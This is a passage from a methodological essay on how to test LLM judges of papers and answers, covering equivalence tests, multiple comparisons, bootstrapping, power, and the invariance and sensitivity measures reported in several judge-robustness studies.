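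A tester can also ask the judge for a finer measure than a rating. Guo had the models estimate each paper's percentile among all submissions. On a set of papers with known decisions, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra gave accepted papers higher ratings than rejected ones about as often as guessing would (0.49 and 0.51, against 0.5 for guessing). Their percentiles did better, at 0.66 and 0.72. The models could evidently tell the papers apart to some extent, but their ratings on the four-point scale didn't show it.

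### Showing that a score stayed the same

Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026) explain in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* that a non-significant result can come from highly variable scores as well as from a small sample. It is therefore weak evidence that neutral edits leave a judge's scores unchanged, which is what the tester hopes to find.

No test can prove that a difference is exactly zero, so an equivalence test needs a margin. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, recommends the *two one-sided tests* procedure, or TOST, with the margin set at the smallest difference that would matter. For a margin of 0.5, one test checks whether the average change is above −0.5 and the other whether it is below +0.5. If both are significant at the 5% level, the tester calls the scores equivalent within half a point. This is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between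 −0.5 and +0.5.

In the example with 508 papers, the 90% interval runs from about −0.13 to −0.01. It lies well inside a margin of 1.0, so the scores before and after the edit are equivalent by that standard. They fail the equivalence test with a margin of 0.1, because the interval extends below −0.1. Failing doesn't show that the real drop is larger than 0.1, since a drop of 0.05 also fits the data.

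The same change is therefore both significantly different from zero and equivalent to zero within a margin of 1.0, and the two results are compatible. *That's just like, your opinion, man*, a psychology study that uses both tests, calls such effects "simply too small to care about". The table below uses a margin of 0.25 and, again, a standard deviation of 0.8. All its rows are invented except the one for −0.07 with 508 papers.

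| Papers | Mean change | 95% interval | 90% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 508 | −0.40 | −0.47 to −0.33 | −0.46 to −0.34 | A drop larger than the margin |
| 508 | −0.07 | −0.14 to 0.00 | −0.13 to −0.01 | A real drop, but equivalent |
| 508 | −0.03 | −0.10 to 0.04 | −0.09 to 0.03 | No significant difference, and equivalent |
| 20 | −0.07 | −0.44 to 0.30 | −0.38 to 0.24 | No significant difference, but too little data to tell |

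With 508 papers, the conclusion depends almost entirely on the margin, and Li and colleagues' margin for the overall score was a full point. The best way to choose a margin is to consider what effect a change of that size would have. *Making 'null effects' informative* gives an example from medicine, in which patients with back pain mark their pain on a 100-millimetre line. The smallest difference that counts is 9 millimetres, because that is the smallest change at which patients say they feel slightly better. For an LLM reviewer, a comparable margin might be the smallest average change that would noticeably alter which papers a conference accepts. If many papers score near the cutoff, this could be a small fraction of a point.

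The tester also has to fix the margin before seeing the scores. Otherwise it's tempting to choose 0.15 after finding an interval that ends at −0.13.

### Many tests of the same papers

A study that measures how several edits affect several scores involves many tests, such as twelve for three edits and four scores. If none of the edits had an effect and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one *p*-value below 0.05 would be 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%.

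The data of Macharla Vasu and colleagues may contain a result of this kind. They rewrote 504 papers to read as if a native or a non-native English speaker had written them, and compared six reviewers' scores. For GPT-5.5, the difference in scores was not significant (*p* = 0.15). But it accepted 6.2% of the papers only in their native version and 3.0% only in their non-native version. That is about 31 papers against 15, and a simple test of the two counts gives a *p*-value of roughly 0.03. A researcher who wanted to report a language bias could have picked that number. Six reviewers and two outcomes make twelve tests, so one such result is not surprising.

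The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the threshold by the number of tests, here 0.05/12, or about 0.004. It is stricter than necessary when the tests are related, as when one judge's scores for soundness and presentation rise and fall together. Sunkavalli uses a more efficient method to compare five pairs of model versions. If there were no real difference between versions, each essay's score would be as likely to rise as to fall, so Sunkavalli repeatedly reverses the signs of the differences at random and records the largest of the five average changes each time. An observed change counts only if it is larger than 99% of those recorded, and all five were. The same method works for edits, provided that all the differences from one paper change sign together.

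Khomiakov and Frellsen (2026), in *Noise-Response Calibration*, ran many more tests. They gave GPT-5 mini tables of data to classify, added increasing amounts of random noise to the numbers, and ran each noise level five times. Testing each dataset separately, they found that accuracy fell significantly as noise increased in 49 of 138. Chance alone would produce about seven such results, so most of the 49 declines are probably real. They label the other 89 datasets "insensitive", which is less certain, because five runs per level may have been too few to detect a decline.

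Dycke and Gurevych made 391 damaged versions of 133 papers, but these provide less information than 391 separate papers would, because versions of the same paper share its peculiarities. If a judge is biased against a paper's topic, or gives the original a score that can hardly fall, this affects all its versions. If the score changes for versions of the same paper had a correlation of 0.5, the 391 versions would be worth only about 200 independent ones, and a standard error that ignored the correlation would be about 30% too small.

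The remedy is to resample whole papers, a form of the *bootstrap*. The tester draws 133 papers at random from the original 133, allowing repeats, and includes every version of each paper drawn. The tester then computes the average change, repeats this a few thousand times, and uses the range of the middle 95% of the averages as the interval. Guo does this with 2,000 draws of papers, and Sunkavalli with 1,000 draws of essays. Drawing individual pairs instead would treat versions of the same paper as unrelated and make the interval too narrow. Treating repeated runs as separate papers would cause the same problem, because scoring 20 papers ten times each still gives a sample of only 20 papers.

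### How many papers are enough?

*Power* is the probability that a study detects an effect of a given size. To detect an average change of δ with 80% power at the usual 5% level, the tester needs about

*n* = 7.85 × *s*² / δ²

papers. With a standard deviation of 0.8, this is about 20 papers for a change of half a point and about 500 for a change of 0.1. Sunkavalli found something similar with real judges. A set of 20 essays was enough to detect four of the five changes between model versions with at least 86% power, but the smallest change needed about 100.

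Showing equivalence within a narrow margin can take far more papers. If the real change in the worked example is −0.07, it is only 0.03 inside a margin of 0.1, and the tester would need about 4,400 papers for an 80% chance of showing equivalence. Few studies of whole papers could include that many, so a very narrow margin may guarantee an inconclusive result.

Some tools for testing judges use very small samples. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) describes a library that automates many of the checks in this field, including scoring exact duplicates to measure stability. Most tests in the demonstration had ten items. If a judge passes eight out of ten, the 95% interval for its real pass rate runs from about 44% to 97%. Ten items are enough to find a judge that fails nearly every time, but not to rank four judges. Dev and colleagues call their findings preliminary.

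A *positive control* can show that a test is able to detect an effect. Macharla Vasu and colleagues told three of their reviewers to give substantial weight to linguistic style and had them score the native and non-native versions of 126 papers. All three now significantly preferred the native versions, which GPT-5.5 scored higher 6.8 times as often as it scored them lower. The researchers conclude that their method can reveal both the presence and the absence of a preference. The first claim seems right, but detecting the strong bias created by the control doesn't rule out a weak one in the ordinary reviewers. They would need an equivalence test for that.

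### Averages that hide opposite changes

If an edit raises half the scores by a point and lowers the other half by a point, the average change is zero, so the judge would look invariant even though every score had changed.

Noise alone can raise some scores and lower others, as it did for the unedited papers in Hatzel and colleagues' study, so finding both isn't enough to show that an edit affects papers differently. A tester can compare how much the score changes vary after an edit with how much they vary when the judge scores the same text twice. If they vary clearly more after the edit, it probably raises some papers' scores and lowers others.

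Splitting the papers into groups chosen in advance can show which papers account for a change in score. In another setting, Hatzel and colleagues allowed the revising model to do whatever might get a paper accepted, including inventing evidence. Across all the papers, the effect was small and did not reach their strict significance threshold of 0.001. Among papers that human reviewers had rejected, 40% of scores rose and 23% fell, which was significant. Among accepted papers, 33% rose and 32% fell. Nearly all the overall improvement was in the rejected papers, which an average over all the papers does not show.

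Studies that use only good papers, as Li and colleagues did, can run into a *ceiling effect*. If a judge gives its top score to every paper above a certain quality, a very good paper can become somewhat worse and keep that score, which makes the judge look less sensitive than it is. The effect also hides unjustified increases, since a score already at the top can't rise in response to exaggerated claims of novelty or smoother prose.

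Khomiakov and Frellsen's tests on text show a similar problem at the bottom of the scale. As they added typos and deleted words, accuracy fell least on film reviews with two possible labels and most on Yelp reviews with five. They suggest that guessing explains part of this, because a guessing model is right half the time with two labels but only a fifth of the time with five.

Mixing good and mediocre papers avoids much of this. Macharla Vasu and colleagues took half their papers from a conference's accepted submissions and half from its rejected ones. This let them check that their main result, a preference for confidently written papers, appeared in both halves for nearly every reviewer.

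### Scores, decisions, ranks and critiques

That preference also shows how much can depend on the choice of outcome. For each of the 504 papers, a language model wrote one version that sounded confident and one with many more hedges. It is debatable whether this edit is neutral, since Chen and colleagues count removing a hedge as strengthening a claim. Six reviewers scored both versions, and a paper counted as accepted if it scored above 4.5.

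| Reviewer | Noise (standard deviation) | Mean score, confident / cautious | Confident version higher / lower / tied (%) | Accepted only if confident / only if cautious (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.48 | 3.6 / 3.5 | 20 / 8 / 72 | 5.6 / 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.49 | 4.6 / 4.2 | 40 / 6 / 54 | 21.0 / 2.8 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 1.24 | 4.7 / 4.5 | 36 / 27 / 37 | 15.1 / 10.1 |
| Gemma 3 | 0.52 | 7.2 / 6.7 | 52 / 9 / 39 | 0.2 / 0.0 |
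| Qwen3 VL | 0.49 | 8.0 / 7.7 | 36 / 10 / 55 | 0.2 / 0.0 |
| GLM-4.7 | 0.85 | 6.1 / 5.3 | 55 / 19 / 26 | 19.6 / 7.9 |

Gemma 3 gave the confident version a higher score for more than half the papers, but this changed almost no decisions because its scores were far above the cutoff of 4.5. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a slightly smaller difference in mean scores between the two versions, yet it accepted 21% of the papers only in their confident version, because its average was close to the cutoff. The number of changed decisions therefore depends on the cutoff as well as on the judge. It's the right measure if a conference uses that cutoff, but a poor one for comparing judges that differ in leniency.

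The direction of the changed decisions also matters. In the table, Gemini 3.5 Flash reached different decisions on about 25% of the papers, favouring the confident version on 15% and the cautious one on 10%. Most of these changes are probably noise, since Gemini is also the least steady of the six judges. For the same reason, comparisons between judges are fair only if they are equally steady under neutral edits.

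Ranks are a better measure than scores when a conference has a fixed number of places. Guo found that two versions of Claude Opus ranked 57 papers fairly similarly, with a correlation of 0.73, although the share of papers on the accept side was 44 percentage points higher for one version than for the other. To measure an edit's effect on rank, a tester should put one edited paper at a time among unedited ones. If the tester edits every paper and every score falls by a point, the ranks stay the same even though the edit lowered the scores.

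Ranks can also be unstable. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark of language models for the German public sector, had GPT-4o mini judge 200 items per task ten times. The uncertainty in the average scores was small, but it was about as large as the gaps between models ranked next to each other. *MÖVE* therefore advises reading the ranking as broad tiers.

If a judge only chooses between two answers, most damage won't change its verdict. A more sensitive measure is the probability that the judging model assigns to each verdict, where its provider makes this available. An edit that lowers the probability of "A is better" from 95% to 60% has clearly affected the judge, although it still chooses A. Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, split such probabilities into several parts:

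log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a*ⱼ*q*ᵢ + *b*ⱼ + δ꜀ + κⱼ꜀ + noise

Here *p* is judge *j*'s probability that the first answer to item *i* is better, under condition *c*. The panel's shared preference is *q*ᵢ, and *a*ⱼ is how strongly judge *j* follows it. The judge's general leaning towards the first answer is *b*ⱼ. The alteration shifts all judges by δ꜀ and judge *j* by a further κⱼ꜀. Ba and colleagues altered the order of the answers and the rubric, but *c* could also stand for a deleted fact. A large δ꜀ would then mean that the deletion affected the whole panel, and a large κⱼ꜀ would mean that judge *j* reacted unusually.

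Numbers alone can't show why a score changed, so a tester should also read the critique. If the hospital paper's score falls, the drop is much better evidence when the critique cites the missing validation than when it criticizes the writing. But critiques and scores don't always match. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, the meta-reviewer described a rebuttal as incomplete but didn't lower the score. Macharla Vasu and colleagues found that reviewers praised the presentation of native-sounding papers more often, but this had almost no relation to the scores.

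To find out whether a judge missed a flaw or saw it but didn't count it against the paper, a tester could adapt an experiment by Guo. He removed the scores and recommendations from reviews written by two versions of a model, then had each version rate both sets of critiques. With the Claude Opus models, the share of accept ratings, averaged over the two raters, was 35 percentage points lower for the newer version's critiques than for the older version's, so much of the newer model's severity was already in what it wrote. A tester could compare ratings of a judge's critiques of an original and a damaged paper in the same way. If the ratings are the same, the review probably either didn't mention the flaw or mentioned it too mildly to affect the rating.

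### What a study should report

- The exact model version, the temperature, the dates of scoring and the number of runs per text.
- How much the scores of unaltered texts vary when the judge scores them again.
- For each damaging and neutral edit, the mean change with its interval, and how many scores rose, fell and stayed the same.
- The equivalence margin, the reason for it, and whether the researchers fixed it in advance.
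- The number of tests, including those that found nothing, and any correction for them.
- The number of base texts, and whether the intervals come from resampling whole texts.
- The baseline scores, with the number at either end of the scale and near any cutoff.
- Changed decisions in both directions.
- How often the written critique names the planted flaw, and whether the score fell in those cases.

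## Is a judge whose scores barely move robust or insensitive?

Suppose the tester makes only neutral edits to the hospital paper, such as switching to British spelling and moving the tables to the end, and the judge gives it a 7 every time. The judge may be robust, but a program that printed 7 for every paper without reading any of them would produce the same scores, however many neutral edits the tester tried. The tester can only tell a robust judge from such a program by also damaging the paper and checking whether the score falls.

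Chen and colleagues therefore describe a judge with two numbers. Let *J*(*x*) be the judge's verdict on a text *x*, and *T*(*x*) the text after an edit *T*. Then

*S* = the probability that *J*(*T*(*x*)) = *J*(*x*) when *T* is neutral

*R* = the probability that *J*(*T*(*x*)) ≠ *J*(*x*) when *T* changes the quality

*S* is the judge's invariance and *R* its sensitivity. An ideal judge would have *S* = 1 and *R* = 1. The program that always prints 7 has *S* = 1 and *R* = 0, while a judge that changed its verdict after every edit would have *S* = 0 and *R* = 1. Both numbers depend on the texts and edits in the test, so an *S* of 0.95 for formatting changes may not hold for paraphrases.

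### Why neither number limits the other

Chen and colleagues prove that a judge can have any combination of *S* and *R*, because *S* depends only on what happens after neutral edits and *R* only on what happens after quality-changing ones. A judge could keep its verdict with any probability after neutral edits and, independently, change it with any probability after quality-changing ones. Researchers could therefore make a judge immune to length, formatting and every other surface feature without learning whether it reacts to a false claim.

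The imaginary judge has to know which kind of edit produced the text, which a real judge doesn't know. In real judges, noise links the two numbers, because random changes of verdict lower *S* and raise *R*. A judge that changes 30% of its verdicts after any edit has *S* = 0.7 and *R* = 0.3. That *R* doesn't show sensitivity to quality, since the judge changes its verdict just as often when an edit leaves quality unchanged.

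The useful comparison is between *R* and 1 − *S*, the rate at which verdicts change after neutral edits. Chen and colleagues' rule is to report *R* only alongside *S* for the same judge, and to interpret *R* only if *S* meets a minimum fixed in advance.

### What a combined score can hide

If the tester averages *S* and *R* into a single number to make judges easier to rank, the program that always prints 7 gets 0.5, the same as a judge that changes its verdict after every edit. Giving *S* 80% of the weight raises the program's score to 0.8.

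*S* + *R* − 1 is zero for both of these judges, and for any judge that reacts equally often to both kinds of edit, so a tester could use it to screen out the worst ones. Chen and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude that no single number can distinguish a valid judge from a broken one. But this measure doesn't show what is wrong with a mediocre judge, because it is the same for one that misses most damage (*S* = 0.95, *R* = 0.32) and one that is too unstable to use (*S* = 0.32, *R* = 0.95).

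BabelJudge, the small benchmark in which KC damages good answers by rule, shows how this can go wrong in practice. It combines four measurements:

reliability = (0.6 × accuracy + 0.4 × consistency) × (1 − 0.8|Δ|) × (1 − 0.7 × max(0, 2*v* − 1))

Accuracy is how often the judge picks the undamaged answer, excluding ties. Consistency is the share of pairs that get the same verdict in both orders. Δ is how much more often the undamaged answer wins when it comes first. *v* is how often the judge prefers an answer that KC made worse by padding.

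Suppose a judge sees 100 pairs, each in both orders. It calls 99 of them ties and picks the undamaged answer in the last pair both times. Its accuracy is 1 because ties don't count, its consistency is 1, and it receives no penalties. The formula therefore gives it a perfect reliability of 1.0, although it missed the damage in 99 pairs.

KC's real results contain a milder case. The only judge was a compressed version of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and its reliability was 0.714 in Hindi, 0.700 in English, 0.695 in Arabic and 0.550 in Swahili. Hindi scored highest even though the judge preferred the padded answer in 25% of its Hindi verdicts, compared with 7.5% in English, because the formula penalizes padding only when *v* exceeds 0.5. With ten original answers per language, the order of the top three means little. The Swahili result is more worrying, since the judge gave the same verdict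 in both orders for only 48% of pairs.

### Comparing judges at the same invariance

A judge's *S* and *R* also depend on how strict its verdicts are. Suppose a judge scores claims from 0 to 10 for how well they fit their evidence, and the tester rejects any claim that scores below a cutoff. The judge gives the original sentence an 8, a neutral rewrite a 7 and an exaggerated version a 5. With a cutoff of 6, the verdict changes only for the exaggerated version, as it should. With a cutoff of 7.5, the neutral rewrite is rejected too, and with a cutoff of 4, all three are accepted.

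Each cutoff gives one pair of values for *S* and *R*, and together these pairs form a curve that Chen and colleagues call the *validity frontier*. It resembles the ROC curve used to compare medical tests. Comparing judges that use different cutoffs can be misleading. A judge with *R* = 0.9 may look far better than one with *R* = 0.1, even though the second would have the higher *S* whenever their cutoffs were set to give both the same *R*.

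Commercial models don't have a cutoff that a tester can adjust, so Chen and colleagues asked each judge for a grade and applied the cutoffs themselves. They then compared the judges at *matched invariance*, using the cutoff for each judge that gave the highest *R* while keeping *S* at 0.90 or more.

The match is only approximate, because a judge that uses few grades allows few cutoffs. The actual values of *S* range from 0.906 to 0.979, which correspond to roughly nine and two changed verdicts out of 96 neutral edits.

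### What the seven judges did

Chen and colleagues tested seven models on the 246 quality-changing and 96 neutral edits that their annotators had approved. All seven are small or inexpensive, and none was its maker's strongest model. The table adds a column for *R* − (1 − *S*), which is how much more a judge reacts to damage than to neutral edits.

| Judge | *S* | *R* | *R* − (1 − *S*) | *R*, wider claims | *R*, more certain claims | Usable cutoffs | Same grade when repeated |
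|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.917 | 0.561 | 0.478 | 0.629 | 0.500 | 9 | 0.41 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano 30B | 0.906 | 0.447 | 0.353 | 0.474 | 0.423 | 7 | 0.83 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.968 | 0.408 | 0.376 | 0.474 | 0.349 | 6 | 1.00 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 0.958 | 0.309 | 0.267 | 0.405 | 0.223 | 4 | 0.96 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.906 | 0.245 | 0.151 | 0.362 | 0.140 | 9 | 0.68 |
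| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.979 | 0.168 | 0.147 | 0.239 | 0.107 | 2 | 0.98 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.979 | 0.093 | 0.072 | 0.095 | 0.092 | 6 | 0.97 |
| Mean | 0.945 | 0.319 | 0.264 | 0.383 | 0.262 | | |

On average, the judges kept their verdict after 94.5% of neutral edits but changed it after only 31.9% of damaging ones. A tester who had made only neutral edits would have rated Llama 4 Scout and GLM-4.7-Flash best, but they were the two least sensitive judges. Nemotron and DeepSeek have the same *S*, so their *R* values (0.447 and 0.245) are directly comparable. Gemini has a lower *R* than Nemotron but also reacted less to neutral edits, and by the added column it was slightly better at telling damaging edits from neutral ones.

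The judges reacted more often when an edit made a claim cover more cases (*R* = 0.383) than when it made the claim more certain (0.262). DeepSeek changed its verdict after 14.0% of the edits that added certainty and 9.4% of the neutral ones, so it hardly distinguished between them.

This gap of 0.121 has the same direction for all seven judges, but it ranges from 0.003 for Llama 4 Scout to 0.222 for DeepSeek. Before measuring anything, Chen and colleagues predicted a gap of 0.33 and said they would consider the idea refuted if the gap was below 0.10. The 95% interval of 0.052 to 0.189 is good evidence of some difference, but the true gap could easily be below their threshold.

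Chen and colleagues also checked whether length explains the gap. The edits that widened a claim usually lengthened the sentence, while those that added certainty usually shortened it. The judges graded longer sentences slightly better, which should have made some of the widened claims harder to detect. Chen and colleagues therefore call 0.121 a lower bound, though their check rules out only length as something that could have inflated it.

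It's less clear why the gap exists. Chen and colleagues had expected certainty to be harder to judge because removing a hedge leaves nothing on the page to notice. The results for individual edits don't fit that well:

| Edit | Share of verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| Strengthen a quantifier ("some" → "all") | 44.5% |
| Extend the claim to a neighbouring domain | 44.5% |
| Delete the conditions of the observation | 37.9% |
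| Restate one observation as a general fact | 35.8% |
| Widen the population | 29.9% |
| Add an intensifier ("markedly") | 23.5% |
| Remove a hedge | 21.0% |
| Reorder the clauses (neutral) | 8.4% |
| Use a more formal register (neutral) | 5.3% |
| Change the formatting (neutral) | 2.9% |

Judges reacted to deleted conditions more often than to an added word such as "markedly", even though a deletion also leaves nothing to notice. The size of the edit doesn't explain their reactions either, since strengthening a quantifier changed sentence length least of the seven damaging edits. Chen and colleagues later grouped the edits by whether they change an explicit statement of scope or a word that expresses degree or possibility. This grouping accounts for 50% of the variation between edits, compared with 40% for their original one, but seven kinds of edit are too few to decide between the two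 explanations.

The low figure for hedges is probably the most important one for peer review. If a judge scores "may reduce readmissions" and "reduces readmissions" the same, it doesn't penalize authors for choosing the bolder wording.

### The most sensitive judge was also the least repeatable

Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest *R*, at 0.561, so even the best judge missed about 44% of the damaging edits. When it graded the same sentence twice at temperature zero, the two grades matched only 41% of the time, so some of its apparent sensitivity may have been noise.

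Noise probably explains little of the 56 percentage points. A verdict changes only when a grade crosses the cutoff, and Haiku changed its verdict after just 8.3% of neutral edits, which are subject to the same noise. If noise affected both kinds of edit equally, it would explain about 8 of the 56 points. It might explain somewhat more, because a damaging edit can push a grade close to the cutoff, where a small random change can reverse the verdict.

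GLM-4.7-Flash repeated its grades 98% of the time, but it effectively used so few different grades that only two cutoffs were usable, which makes exact repetition an easier test for it than for Haiku. Averaging several grades can reduce Haiku's noise, but it doesn't help a judge that gives the damaged and undamaged sentences the same grade every time.

Haiku may have benefited from having more cutoffs to choose from. Chen and colleagues appear to have chosen each judge's cutoff and measured its *R* on the same sentences, and the best of nine cutoffs is more likely to look good by luck than the best of two. Choosing the cutoff on half the sentences and measuring *R* on the other half would avoid this.

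### What limits these figures

Chen and colleagues treat *S* as an upper bound. They call *R* a lower bound, partly because the test records no reaction when a judge lowers its grade without crossing the cutoff.

But the measured *R* could also be too high. Noise can inflate it, as Haiku's grades illustrate. The definition also counts a change of verdict in either direction, so a judge that rejected a careful claim and accepted the exaggerated version would score as sensitive.

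The test sentences were all in English, and each came with a short piece of evidence. Finding an exaggeration in a 20-page paper is a different and probably harder task, because the evidence may be in a table far from the claim.

Chen and colleagues also report in the abstract that telling a model to be accurate makes its claims narrower but more certain, though they state in the body of the paper that they haven't measured this. They planned to test whether combining several judges or repeated runs raises *S* without raising *R*, but they haven't done so.

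### Verdicts that change in the wrong direction

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, a September 2026 preprint by Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues, shows how much the direction matters. The study used 500 conversations, with one criterion each, from HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of health conversations with grading criteria written by clinicians. For each conversation, a small model, Mistral-7B, wrote one answer meant to meet the criterion and another meant to violate it. Qwen2.5-7B then judged each answer separately, and 493 pairs were usable.

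| Verdicts on the two answers | Pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Good answer passes, bad answer fails | 186 | 37.7% |
| Good answer fails, bad answer passes | 88 | 17.8% |
| Both pass | 107 | 21.7% |
| Both fail | 112 | 22.7% |

This judge changed its verdict in 274 of 493 pairs, so by Chen and colleagues' definition its *R* would be 0.556, almost the same as Claude Haiku 4.5's. But nearly a third of this judge's changes went in the wrong direction.

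Guessing would give 25% in each row of the table, so the judge did only slightly better than guessing. Its verdict was right for about 60% of the individual answers. Bagaria and colleagues list a temperature of 1.0, which adds randomness, for all their model queries, and they made no neutral edits that could show how often noise alone changes a verdict.

The low figure may also partly reflect flaws in the answers. Mistral-7B wrote two whole answers for each pair, so they can differ in many ways besides the criterion. A small model also may not always satisfy a clinician's requirement. Bagaria and colleagues checked the pairs by hand but don't report how many were faulty.

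The researchers first tested whether they could predict a verdict without seeing the answer. They trained a classifier on the criteria alone, and on unseen criteria it predicted the judge's verdicts with a balanced accuracy of 0.80 to 0.88, where 0.50 is chance. Some criteria are harder to meet than others, so this result doesn't prove that the judge ignored the answers. The paired test is better evidence because the judge applies the same criterion to both answers in a pair.

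Bagaria and colleagues also kept the answers fixed and reversed the criteria, which tests how the judge responds to its instructions rather than to the text. The expected reversal of the verdict occurred in 16.8% of 1,000 cases with answers from the model Gemma and 32.2% with answers from LLaMA.

I would be careful with these two numbers: a criterion and its reverse aren't always exact opposites.

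A criterion might require the answer to recommend emergency care, and its reverse might require the answer to advise against it. An answer that does neither fails both, so the judge is right to keep its verdict. In 82.4% of the Gemma cases and 64.7% of the LLaMA cases, the judge answered "not met" both times, so many of the apparent failures may be correct verdicts.

### Two earlier tests that seem to disagree

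Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists*, ran a large early test of judges of chatbot answers, which they named FBI. GPT-4 Turbo answered 500 prompts and then inserted errors into its own answers. The errors were of 22 kinds, in four groups:

- Factual errors, such as changing 1987 to 1887 or removing a crucial fact.
- Reasoning errors, such as using 2π*r* for the area of a circle, or giving a wrong final answer after a correct solution.
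- Failures to follow instructions, such as ignoring a required format.
- Writing errors, from misspelt words to events in the wrong order.

Students then checked every alteration. If one didn't justify a lower score, they moved it to the neutral group, which also contained paraphrases by Gemini 1.5 Pro. The final set of 2,400 altered answers has 1,884 damaged and 516 neutral ones. Edits that failed to lower an answer's quality make a good control because they resemble the real damage more closely than paraphrases do.

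Five judges missed more than half of the quality drops on average, even with the best models and prompts. They did better when they had a correct reference answer. Some misses are forgivable, since an otherwise excellent answer with a few misspelt words may still deserve a 9 out of 10. But Doddapaneni and colleagues also found unforgivable misses, in which the judge identified the error in its explanation but left the score unchanged.

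A year later, *DHP Benchmark* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reached a more favourable conclusion. The researchers took 100 texts from each of six datasets of summaries, story endings, answers and translations, and damaged their characters, words or sentences. Where the texts were long enough, they made a minor and a major version of the damage. In news summaries, for example, the minor version deleted 10 characters and the major one 50.

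Each judge scored the original and damaged texts separately. Wang and colleagues tested whether the damaged texts scored lower, using the Wilcoxon test, and converted the *p*-value into a *discernment score*:

*D* = log₀.₀₅(*p*)

A *p*-value of 0.05 gives *D* = 1, and 0.0025 gives *D* = 2. Most judges averaged above 1, and GPT-4 Turbo did best overall. The hardest dataset was a set of scientific article summaries, where every judge except GPT-4 Turbo fell below 1 for at least one kind of damage.

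These results are compatible with FBI's. Suppose a judge lowers the scores of 30 out of 100 damaged texts by one point, raises 5 by one point and leaves 65 unchanged. The *p*-value is about 0.00001, so *D* is about 3.8, far above the threshold of 1. Yet the judge did not lower the scores of 70 of the 100 damaged texts.

*D* also grows with the number of texts. If 100 texts give a *p*-value of 0.01, *D* is 1.5, and 400 texts with the same pattern of changes would give about 4.4. Since Wang and colleagues made no neutral edits, a high *D* doesn't show whether the judge would have lowered its scores after them too.

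Wang and colleagues asked ten language-technology experts to vote on which score each kind of damage should lower, then used the votes to weight the *p*-values, a refinement that would be useful in peer review. With these weights, Llama3-8B's worst result on the translations fell below 1. The model had often lowered the wrong score in response to the damage, as a reviewer might mark down a paper's presentation when the fault is in its methods.

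### When the expected label replaces the baseline

Dev and colleagues tested four judges on four benchmarks with their library, the Judge Reliability Harness. Their *label flip* edits rewrite an answer so that the correct verdict reverses, while their neutral edits change its layout, wording or length.

Some perturbation studies report how often a judge's verdict on the altered text matches the label that text should get, rather than comparing the verdict with the judge's original one. A low match rate after a neutral edit can therefore mean either that the edit changed the verdict or that the judge already disagreed with the label before the edit.

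The average results across the four judges show why this matters:

| Test | Student essays (scored 1 to 6) | HarmBench (harmful content) | FORTRESS (security misuse) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | 37.5% | 68.2% | 83.3% |
| Three layout changes | 35.0–52.5% | 50.0–61.7% | 72.5–82.5% |
| Paraphrase | 60.0% | 71.7% | 57.5% |
| Label flip | Not run | 63.3% | 50.0% |

Dev and colleagues conclude that layout changes harm judges more than paraphrases do. But on the essays, judges matched the label for only 37.5% of exact copies, so the low figures after layout changes are not evidence that layout was the cause. On FORTRESS, judges did worse after paraphrases than after layout changes. Only HarmBench fits the conclusion reasonably well, and these tests are very small.

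The label flips are more informative. On FORTRESS, where verdicts are mostly yes or no, the judges matched the expected label for 83% of exact copies but only 50% of reversed answers. Evidently, they often kept their verdict when the correct one had changed.

Dev and colleagues altered records of what an agent had done on AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful tasks for AI agents. They added a rule violation to 16 records and edited another 16 to move the agent's behaviour towards compliance. A judge that always reported a violation would be right on every record in the first set and wrong on every record in the second, so the two sets together expose a judge that never changes its verdict, without any neutral edits. GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick each got 14 of the damaged records and 15 of the improved ones right. Claude Opus 4.5 also got 15 improved records right but only 11 damaged ones, while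 Gemini 2.5 Pro got 14 damaged records right but only 12 improved ones.

### Which figures can be compared

All of these studies found judges that missed a substantial share of deliberate damage. Two of them, FBI and the study by Dev and colleagues, also found cases where a judge's score didn't match what it wrote. On AgentHarm, Claude Sonnet 4.5's written reasoning contradicted its score so often that Dev and colleagues replaced it with Opus 4.5.

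The headline percentages are much harder to compare, because the same behaviour would produce different numbers in different studies.

| Study | What the main figure measures | Random yes-or-no verdicts would give | Neutral edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Verdicts that change after damage | 50% | 96 |
| Bagaria and colleagues | Pairs with the right verdict on both answers | 25% | None |
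| Doddapaneni and colleagues | Damaged answers that the judge fails to penalise | Depends on the scale | 516 |
| Wang and colleagues | Evidence that scores fell at all | Usually below *D* = 1 | None |
| Dev and colleagues | Verdicts that match the expected label | 50% on yes-or-no tests | Layout, wording and length |
| KC | Pairs in which the judge picks the undamaged answer | 50% | None |

Chen and colleagues' average of 31.9% is lower than Bagaria and colleagues' 37.7%, but Chen and colleagues' judges changed only 5.5% of their verdicts after neutral edits, so most of their reactions to damage were probably real. Bagaria and colleagues' judge performed close to chance. The task also matters. Qwen2.5-7B was right about 60% of the time when it judged single answers for Bagaria and colleagues, whereas KC's compressed version of the model picked the undamaged English answer in 81.5% of its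 decided comparisons. Seeing both answers side by side may have helped, and cut sentences or corrupted numbers may also be easier to spot than a breached clinical criterion.

### Do newer judges do better?

These studies can't settle that, because recent studies don't always test recent judges. Bagaria and colleagues published in 2026, as did KC, but both tested a model from 2024. Chen and colleagues used more recent models, but only small ones, and their edits changed a word or a clause. Their judges missed 68% of the damage, compared with just over half in FBI, but that could be because their edits were subtler.

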